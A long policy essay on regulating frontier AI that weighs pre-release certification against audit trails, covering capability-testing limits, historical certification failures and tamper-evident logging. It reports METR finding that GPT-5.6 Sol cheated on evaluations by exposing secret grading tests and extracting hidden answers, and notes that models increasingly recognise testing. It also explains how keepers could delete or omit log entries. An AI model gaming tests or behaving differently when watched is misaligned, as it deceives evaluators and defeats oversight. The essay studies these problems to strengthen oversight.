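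Published weights are the clearest example. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it, withdraw it or block a customer, but it can do none of these things once people have downloaded the weights. The European Commission can order a recall, but no order would reach every private copy. A penalty can therefore influence only the decision to publish. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of one of its open models, but not if rivals learned from the model, hurried their own work and released something dangerous. Weil concludes that direct regulation of open releases may be warranted. The argument for approval is especially strong here, but accurate tests are also especially important, because a certifier that approves a dangerous model by mistake cannot undo the release.

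Some harms also spread faster than investigators can work. An outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 250-fold in eight weeks, roughly the time OpenAI took to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic. Records might still help doctors by showing how someone had designed the pathogen, but only after deterrence had failed. An audit trail would also do little to deter an attacker who expects to die or whose own government protects them.

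### The reply that most harms are frequent and bounded

Supporters of audit trails can answer that the system shouldn't be judged by catastrophes, because it will mostly deal with much smaller harms, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy or an assistant recommending the wrong mortgage. In these cases the company can pay, the victim can recover, and similar cases follow soon enough for everyone to learn from them. Companies also learn from repeated cases what courts regard as careful, which reduces the uncertainty that worried Kolstad and colleagues.

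Markets already discourage many of these harms. Customers avoid unreliable products, so developers compete to fix common faults. Trout reports that insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen by 2025, though insurers have since begun to exclude more of them. An audit trail helps most when customers cannot protect themselves, as when a borrower cannot tell that the bank's assistant gave bad advice. Approving the base model would have done little for that borrower, because the bank changed the model afterwards.

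The reply is right about the number of harms but may be wrong about the total damage. The expected harm in illustration A equals that of 1,000 decisions like that in illustration B. But if the chance of catastrophe in A were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the expected harm would be only $500,000, a tenth of that in B. Experts disagree widely about the probabilities, and because no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened yet, records of past accidents cannot resolve the disagreement.

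## Whether tests before release predict what a model does afterwards

When a certifier cannot judge from past accidents how dangerous a model is, it has to test the model. Some tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do when directed to, such as break into a computer network. Others measure behaviour, such as how often a model deceives its user without being asked to.

### Why a capability score is only a minimum

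If a model completes an attack on a test network, the examiners know that it can. A failure shows them only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time they gave it, and a customer may give it more.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured the effect of one of these limits, the number of tokens a model may use. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and examiners usually stop a run after a fixed number of them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results for models given a range of token budgets on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare. About 8 per cent of the narrower hacking tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours,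 and no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimates the longest hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, put the doubling time of this measure at 4.7 months as of February, using the smaller budget. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so an examiner who used the smaller budget would have underestimated these models by about a year of progress.

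Longer tests help, but they get expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same amount. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, getting from 50 to 70 per cent takes 16 times as many tokens, and the rate may still be rising at that point. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on seven models, reports no plateau at the budgets tested. Token prices also fall, so an attack that is too expensive for most criminals when a certifier approves a model may be affordable a year later.

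More tokens don't always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own results, for instance by running the code it has written. Tests of written advice may therefore come closer to a model's real limit than tests of hacking. But users can also improve a model by connecting it to better tools or to software that helps it plan, and AISI acknowledges that its simple set-up understates what models can do.

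### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A score can also depend on how examiners treat a model that cheats. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR both the finished model and a version without its usual safeguards, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR set the model a series of software tasks to estimate the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate.

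The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In some tasks it hid code in its draft answers that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

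If a law refused approval to any model that could do 50 hours of skilled software work by itself, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass or fail on the same evidence, depending on a scoring rule that legislators had probably never considered. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but a certifier who reached it this way would be relying on the applicant's own figures when its independent measurement had failed.

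The cheating did give evidence about the model's behaviour, though. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents of misbehaviour, because a company that catches these would probably catch worse. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that it had learned to hide it. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle the question, because the examiner would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

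Examiners can leave a margin for error. When METR evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried to estimate the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months, and asked whether that would be dangerous. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months. At that rate, six months of progress would multiply the length by about 2.7. A margin of that size is useful, but it would not have covered the sevenfold difference AISI found between two token budgets in hacking tests.

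### The version examined and the version released

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control network. AISI then received a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

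With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, and other tests show a similar gap. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the later one was much better. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the later version on 7 April. AISI's first published results therefore understated the abilities of the model that partners were using.

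A certifier could approve one exact version and use a short standard test to flag later versions for a full examination, but such tests soon become too easy. AISI's narrow set has only six hacking tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos completed all six on every attempt, so its score on them could not have shown any further improvement.

### Passing a test and being safe in use

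Chance also limits what a small test can show. Suppose a model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten. Examiners who try it ten times have a 35 per cent chance of never seeing it succeed. An attacker who tries 50 times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI counts a simulated network as solved if the model succeeds in any of 16 attempts, whereas AISI averages over single attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 81 per cent chance of solving the network by OpenAI's method, and would average 10 per cent by AISI's. OpenAI's method is more useful to a certifier who worries about a persistent attacker. Because developers use different methods, anyone comparing models across system cards, the reports developers publish about new models, has to check which method each one used.

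Rare misbehaviour is harder to rule out. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. At a million conversations a day after release, it would happen about ten times a day. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with that confidence would take about 3 million trials without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if the test conversations resemble the ones people will have.

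Test conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. A certifier that refused a model because of such a result might keep a useful product from the public to prevent attacks that would have failed anyway.

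### What testing achieved with Mythos Preview

Despite these faults, the Mythos tests revealed a large improvement in hacking ability. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 16 for the next best model. Anthropic, which had also seen a leap in its own tests, decided against a general release. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* recounts that Anthropic gave access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

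Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because the launch of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

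The evidence was weaker on finding unknown flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

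A certifier may care less about whether Mythos broke the trend than about whether it had become dangerous. Zvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not really break the trend, given its larger size and the time elapsed, but that hacking ability had still crossed a frightening threshold. Epoch AI likewise expected that wide access to such a model would force companies to fix flaws much faster.

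This is good evidence that tests can detect a large advance in an ability examiners already know to look for, early enough for someone to act. It is weaker evidence for a licensing law, because Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily and nobody can tell how much harm an open release would have done. A company with less money or more reckless managers might have released the model despite the same results, which is the best reason to make such restrictions compulsory.

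### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated review

Other products have been certified for much longer. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft in 2017, after a process of about five years.

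The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. The House transportation committee's September 2020 investigation report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. The committee found that several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this session but did not tell the agency.

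Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that the FAA knew about the system but received information in fragments, through separate groups of officials. This made it difficult for anyone at the agency to see what the whole system could do.

The FAA was slow to act even after the first crash. Its staff estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but kept the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

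Boeing had run a test that revealed the danger, so better tests alone would not have prevented the crashes. The people who knew the result worked for Boeing, and the regulator never connected the pieces of information it had been given. An AI certifier would face the same problem if it relied on developers to run the tests, as most current proposals would. The secret repeat tests in *Certified Safe* would not expose a test that the developer never mentioned. To bring such tests to light, the law would need to require developers to disclose every relevant test, including abandoned ones, and to protect staff who report omissions.

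Current AI evaluators are less independent than this. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right, it says, to block any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

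### PIP and a certifier that examined the paperwork

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certificate for its breast implants but filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Under European law, a private body chosen and paid by the manufacturer assesses such products. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which examined PIP's design documents and quality-control system.

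In *Schmitt* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that certifiers such as TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, though they had to investigate if they had evidence that a product might not comply. According to the judgment, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected its business records or ordered tests of the implants. The patient who brought the case argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

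French inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010, after doctors had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A British expert group led by Sir Bruce Keogh concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term toxic effect. The EU now requires certifiers to inspect manufacturers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years.

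TÜV's approval applied to a product that PIP had described and then stopped making. A frontier developer could put its certifier in a similar position without fraud, by updating its model. The certifier could detect changed weights by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights it examined with that of the weights in use, which is easier than cutting open an implant. But it would need access to the developer's servers, and the fingerprint would not show changes to the tools or instructions given to the model.

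### Thalidomide and the cost of delay

American drug approval prevented much of the harm thalidomide could have done in the United States, even though no test had predicted that harm. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, did not yet know about the birth defects, but she found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the agency's 60-day deadline. The drug was still unapproved when doctors identified the danger in late 1961.

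Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide because the company had to prove it was safe. The same burden of proof would let an AI certifier refuse a model whose danger it had not foreseen. But the rule did not apply to tablets that the company gave to more than 1,000 American doctors for a supposed trial, and the FDA knew of 17 affected children in the United States.

AI examiners have no test as good as the controlled trials used for drugs, which predict fairly well how a drug will work in later use. In these trials, patients with the disease take the drug itself, researchers compare them with others who do not, and the molecule stays the same after approval. In 1962 Congress began to require evidence from controlled studies that a drug works. With help from the National Academy of Sciences, the FDA reviewed drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443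 products ineffective.

Caution also keeps useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and Peltzman attributed the shortfall to the law. He then used sales to estimate what patients would have gained from the missing drugs, and subtracted the money they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

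Peltzman's estimate assumes that the law caused the whole decline. The thalidomide disaster might have made companies and doctors more careful even without legislation, and researchers may have run short of easy discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something other than American law was therefore reducing innovation too, although the gap between the countries suggests that the law had a substantial effect.

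Later disputes were about the speed of review. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most 56,000. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. Together, the studies suggest that hiring more reviewers is a safer way to save time than making existing ones hurry.

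Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. One drawback of delay is that defenders wait longer for a tool that could find flaws in their software, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some of them early. Another is that a frontier model becomes outdated much sooner than a drug. At AISI's February rate, the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete would grow more than fourfold during a ten-month review. If all developers faced the same wait, each might still sell its model profitably, but a developer in a country without the rule would gain most of a year on them.

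Peltzman also assumes in his calculation that a bad product harms only its buyers, which would not be true of a model that helped someone start a pandemic. The risk of harm to others justifies a long delay for models near a dangerous threshold, but not for every release by a large company.

### Whether examiners could keep pace

Governments can already complete a fair number of evaluations. By May 2026 CAISI, the US testing body, had finished more than 40, including some of still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Longterm Wiki reports that AISI tested over 30 systems in two years. These evaluations informed governments and companies, but they did not have to support a legal decision that a rejected applicant could challenge in court.

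AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, said that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. A director appointed in April had lost the job within days, and the successor had resigned after a few months. Officials had also asked staff to report informally to the White House, which worried critics who wanted the centre's findings to be free of political influence.

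An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed up to 90 days for the US government's voluntary 30-day review, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the government completed the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. The government later refused to release key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information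 on AI Testing Framework*.

Thirty days may be enough to run existing tests, but it is unlikely to be enough to design new ones. Examiners will need new tests regularly because the best models now complete the hardest tasks in the old sets. AISI is building networks with active defences for this reason. Human experts also need to attempt each long task first, so that examiners know how difficult it is. Longer tests use more computing power, and a test that gives a model network access needs careful containment because the test itself can cause harm.

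Funding is probably the easier problem to fix. A fee of 0.1 per cent on Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would raise $17 million for a pooled fund, more than CAISI receives in a year. Qualified people are harder to find, and the companies they would examine can pay them much more.

A certifier with AISI's staff could probably examine in depth the few models each year that are large advances, but it could not do the same for every update to them.

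## How a tamper-evident log works and what it cannot prove

Developers change their models more often than examiners can test them, so much of the evidence about later versions has to come from records. The company under investigation usually keeps those records, and it can edit a digital file without leaving a mark. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, contrasted digital files with a scientist's paper notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to add or remove anything unnoticed. They wanted a digital equivalent that would work even if the people keeping the record were dishonest.

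### From a fingerprint to a chain

Their main tool was the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the file contains one word or a whole library. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. The function must be easy to compute, but it must be practically impossible to find two different files with the same hash. Someone who has kept only the hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash unless those contents are easy to guess.

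A hash chain protects a sequence of records by including in each new entry the hash of the entry before it. If a bank alters entry 3 of its log, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches the copy in entry 4. The bank can correct that copy, but this changes the hash of entry 4, so it also has to change entry 5, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the first entry that doesn't match.

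However, a bank that controls the whole file can quickly recompute all the later hashes and produce a valid chain. It can also delete the last hundred entries, leaving a shorter chain that is still valid. A chain is therefore good evidence against the bank only if someone outside the bank has a copy of a recent hash. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) state the general principle that proving a document existed by a certain date requires using it to cause an event that others can observe. Printing the document's hash in a newspaper would meet this requirement.

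Haber and Stornetta spread the copies among a time-stamping service's customers. The service linked each customer's certificate to the previous ones, so it could not backdate a document without contradicting certificates that other people already held. It could still prepare a chain of fake certificates long enough that anyone checking it would give up. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later described a collusion attack on the scheme, as an example of how a protocol can fail even when its underlying algorithms are secure.

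### A log of eight entries

Checking a chain is slow because an auditor has to go through every entry between two known points. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The log keeper hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains.

The example below uses a toy hash function that multiplies the first number in a pair by 3 and the second by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. The numbers 31 and 26, for example, give 93 + 182 = 275, so their hash is 75. The table shows a log of eight entries before and after someone alters entry 3.

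| Level | Original log | After the change to entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the eight entries | 12, 45, 31, 26, 50, 08, 63, 19 | 12, 45, **57**, 26, 50, 08, 63, 19 |
| Hashes of pairs | 51, 75, 06, 22 | 51, **53**, 06, 22 |
| Hashes of fours | 78, 72 | **24**, 72 |
| Root | 38 | **76** |

One number changes at each level, and the root goes from 38 to 76. Anyone who had written down 38 would know that the log had changed.

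Suppose a customer has a copy of entry 3, whose hash is 31, and knows that the root was 38. The bank can prove that the entry is in the log by supplying the hashes 26, 51 and 72. The customer combines 31 with 26 to get 75, then 51 with 75 to get 78, and finally 78 with 72 to get 38, which matches the root. The customer never sees the other seven entries, which may concern other people.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this proof, so a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on 80 million events in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their proofs, which included more than the hashes, took about 3 kilobytes, whereas a chain might have needed 800 megabytes. A single processor core could log 1,750 events a second, or about 150 million a day. Making a log tamper-evident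 therefore takes little computing power, even for a popular AI service.

### How a log keeper proves that it has only added entries

The root also changes when the keeper honestly adds an entry, so a new root alone is not a sign of tampering. The keeper has to show that the new log contains the whole of the old one. When the toy log had four entries, its root was 78. Once it has eight, the keeper supplies the hash 72, and an auditor combines 78 with 72 to get the new root, 38. This consistency proof shows that the first four entries are unchanged, without revealing any of them. Most proofs need a few more hashes, but a log of a billion entries never needs more than 31.

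The toy function would be useless in practice because a dishonest keeper could forge a proof. After altering entry 3, the keeper could supply 06 instead of 72. The numbers 78 and 06 combine to give 76, the root of the altered log, so the false proof would pass. Nobody knows how to find such a substitute with SHA-256.

The keeper also signs each root with a private digital key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it. The keeper can still sign a false statement but can't easily deny having made it. If the keeper signs two roots that no consistency proof can connect, an auditor can show a court both signed roots as evidence of tampering.

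### Split views and outside witnesses

A dishonest bank could keep two versions of its log. It could show the customer the version with root 38 and the regulator the version with root 76, then add every new entry to both. The customer and the regulator would each receive valid proofs for years, and they would discover this "split view" only by comparing roots.

Crosby and Wallach require everyone who submits an event to pass the resulting root on to auditors immediately, and the auditors to compare the roots they receive. The keeper can instead publish its roots somewhere everyone will see the same ones. At least one auditor has to be honest, and somebody has to check the entries, because a keeper that knows nobody will audit a particular entry can alter it without being caught.

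A witness is an outside party that collects roots and checks them against each other. It stores very little and never has to see the entries, so a university or a foreign regulator could witness a frontier developer's log without learning the developer's secrets.

The keeper should not be able to choose friendly witnesses. In a second scheme, Haber and Stornetta used the hash of each document to select the people who had to sign it. If half the possible witnesses were corrupt and each document needed 30 signatures, a forger would have to try about a billion documents to find one that selected only corrupt witnesses. Random selection is much less effective when the pool is small, and there may be only a few organisations that both a developer and a regulator would accept.

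### DigiNotar's missing certificate

The best working example of such logs comes from website security. A browser checks that a bank's website really belongs to the bank by using a certificate, a digital document in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that browsers in 2011 trusted about 600 authorities, any of which could vouch for any site.

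That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created false certificates for Google, Skype and many other sites. In *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, an interim report on the security firm Fox-IT's investigation, Prins (2011) counted 531 known false certificates and found that about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran, had connected using the false Google certificate. Whoever controlled those connections could have read the users' email. DigiNotar had discovered and revoked some of the certificates on 19 July, but it did not immediately warn its customers or the government. The breach became public only on 29 August, after a user in Iran posted about a warning from the Chrome browser.

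DigiNotar's records could not show how much damage the intruder had done. They did not include the false Google certificate, so nobody knew how many others were missing, and the intruder had deleted parts of the logs. Fox-IT's final report, quoted in CIO's *One year after DigiNotar breach, Fox-IT details extent of compromise*, says that DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers the intruder had broken into. A hash chain on those servers would have added little protection, because the intruder could have recomputed it.

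Advance approval had failed too. An independent auditor checked DigiNotar against a European standard every year, but one weak password gave access to all its certificate servers. No complete list of the false certificates existed, so browser makers had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, and the company went bankrupt.

### Certificate Transparency and the removal of Symantec

Two years later, three Google engineers proposed in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) that authorities record their certificates in public logs built on Merkle trees. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the certificate within a fixed time. The website presents the receipt along with the certificate, and a browser can refuse a certificate that has none. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy now requires receipts from two logs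 for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. The receipts must come from at least two different log operators.

If this system had existed in 2011 and the intruder had logged the Google certificate, Google could have found it by searching the logs for its own name. If the intruder had not logged it, Chrome would have rejected it.

The logs make false certificates much faster to discover, but only if site owners check the logs. They do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that someone can use a false certificate for at most twice the log's publication delay before it becomes available for inspection, which is two days if the log promises to publish within 24 hours. DigiNotar's false Google certificate was revoked seven weeks after it was created.

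The system's greatest success was exposing bad practice at Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. In September 2015 Google checked the logs and found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, which Symantec employees had created as a test. Further checks turned up many more unauthorised certificates, and in January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found another batch in the logs. Google investigated and concluded that Symantec had let other companies issue certificates without proper supervision. Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, decided to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages. Symantec sold its certificate business later that year, and in October 2018 Chrome stopped accepting the remaining certificates from Symantec's old system.

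In 2011 ENISA worried that some authorities were too large to remove because so many websites depended on them. The staged withdrawal showed that browser makers could remove even a very large one if they gave websites time to switch. They didn't need a court order or proof that anyone had suffered harm.

Certificate Transparency is strong evidence that public records can expose misconduct that audits have missed. It is weaker evidence for relying on records instead of approval, because it uses both. Certificate authorities have to pass audits before browsers trust them, and they log their certificates because browsers would otherwise reject the certificates. Google Chrome recognises a log only after its operator has completed an application process.

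Split views remain a problem even in Certificate Transparency. Laurie and colleagues leave the method for comparing roots undefined and conclude that browsers have to treat each log as a trusted party. Their specification is formally experimental, not an internet standard. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* points out that several log operators could still collude to hide a certificate. The remedy it describes is to check the receipts that browsers encounter against the logs. But a browser that queries a log about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting.

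This method would be harder to apply to AI. A false certificate works only if a browser accepts it, so browsers can reject certificates that have no receipt. A language model's answer is useful even without a receipt. A payment company could refuse instructions from an AI agent that had no receipt, but someone who wants help with a pathogen will accept an unlogged answer. Certificates are also public documents that anyone can inspect, while most conversations with AI systems are private.

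### Missing events and false entries

Suppose the bank's assistant had nine conversations and the bank recorded only eight. The root would still be 38, and every inclusion and consistency proof would still work. Numbering the entries would not reveal the gap either if the bank numbered only the conversations it recorded. Crosby and Wallach guarantee that nobody can secretly hide or change an event after someone has inserted it correctly, but not that anyone will insert it.

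Omissions can be accidental. A server may crash before it writes an entry, or engineers may add a new server and forget to switch on its logging. In either case, an auditor could discover the gap only by checking the log against a second source, as tax offices do when they cross-match records.

A log also preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones. If the bank records that version 12 of its assistant was running when it was really version 13, the hashes will prove only that the entry has not changed since. Haber and Stornetta note that a time-stamp shows that a document existed by a certain date, but someone may have written it much earlier. A developer could also log the hashes of two contradictory risk assessments and later reveal only the one that suited it.

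Logging hashes instead of text also limits what an investigator can learn. If a customer produces a copy of a conversation, the investigator can hash it and check whether it matches the log. But if the customer has lost the copy and the bank has deleted the original, the investigator can tell from the hash only that some conversation took place.

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show why something happened. It might show that the assistant began recommending unsuitable mortgages an hour after an engineer changed its instructions. The change may have been the cause, or the bank may have connected a faulty list of rates that same morning. Investigators could test this by running the assistant with the old instructions and then the new ones, if the bank had kept both. The log could also include the model's written reasoning, but it does not always reflect what determined the answer.

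### Keys, trusted hardware and independent capture

Whoever holds the signing key can sign false entries and rewrite anything added since an outsider last saved a root. If the bank sends its root to a witness once a day, it has up to a day to remove an embarrassing entry. Sending roots every minute would leave much less time and require few resources.

One defence against intruders is to replace the key after each entry and destroy the old one. Someone who breaks in on Tuesday then has no key to forge Monday's entries. Crosby and Wallach call this protection forward integrity. It works only if the log keeper was honest until the break-in, which may be true of a hacked company, but a dishonest company could keep copies of the old keys.

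Trusted hardware would make that harder. A tamper-resistant chip can hold a key that even the chip's owner cannot easily extract, and can be designed not to sign two different histories. It can also sign a statement of which software the machine is running, a process called attestation. An outsider could then check that an approved logging program was running alongside the model. This provides some evidence of completeness, which hashes alone can't. But it covers only machines that have the chip, and a developer could run another copy of the model elsewhere. The chip must also withstand attacks by the developer, which has complete physical access to it in its own data centre.

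Independent capture means someone outside the log keeper's control records the same events. Fox-IT used a form of it to look for certificates missing from DigiNotar's records. Browsers often check with an authority whether a certificate is still valid, and each request includes the certificate's serial number. Prins explains that Fox-IT monitored these requests for serial numbers that were not in the records. As a precaution, DigiNotar's server began reporting any unknown certificate as revoked.

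Some browsers never made such requests, and ENISA notes that attackers could block or fake them. But an incomplete outside record can still be useful. A single genuine certificate missing from DigiNotar's files was enough to show that the files were incomplete.

### The 2026 prototype and the internet drafts

The audit-trail prototype that Ojewale and colleagues published in 2026 has few of these protections. It is a small, free software library that developers can attach to common AI tools with a few lines of code. It records events during training, and for each request to a running model it stores hashes of the request and the answer. Managers can enter approvals and exceptions, with reasons. The library writes all of this to one file, protected by a SHA-256 chain.

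The prototype shows that collecting these records in one place is fairly easy, but this doesn't make them reliable evidence against the company that keeps them. The file has no signatures, and the software does not send its hashes to anyone outside, so an employee who could edit the file could change an entry, recompute the later hashes and pass the library's integrity check. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this works only if someone has an outside copy of the last hash. They suggest signatures and external time-stamping for stronger versions. They report no measurements of speed or cost, and say future field experiments should test whether audit trails change anyone's behaviour.

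Two other proposals are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Individuals can submit drafts, and each version expires after six months. Neither proposal is a standard, and both versions described here were due to expire by the end of September 2026.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for logging the actions of AI agents. Each record identifies the agent, its software version, the type of action and the outcome, and includes the hash of the previous record. A common format would make logs from different companies much easier to compare. But signatures are optional, and the agent signs with its own key, which the company running it may control.

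The draft also leaves several ways to remove evidence. It starts a new chain for each session, so a company could delete an entire session without breaking any of the others. A session with no closing record counts as a probable crash, so a company could delete the last few actions and blame a technical fault. For privacy reasons, the draft lets a company replace a record with a marker that keeps the original hash, and auditors are supposed to accept the resulting break in the chain. An auditor would see that the company had deleted something, but might not be able to tell whether privacy was the real reason.

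Sharif's draft recommends but does not require storing a final hash for each session in a separate system that allows only additions. This would expose many later deletions if an outsider ran the system and received the hashes promptly. Crosby and Wallach offer a better way to handle deletion. The parties agree in advance which kinds of entry the keeper may remove, and the keeper can then prove that it has removed nothing else.

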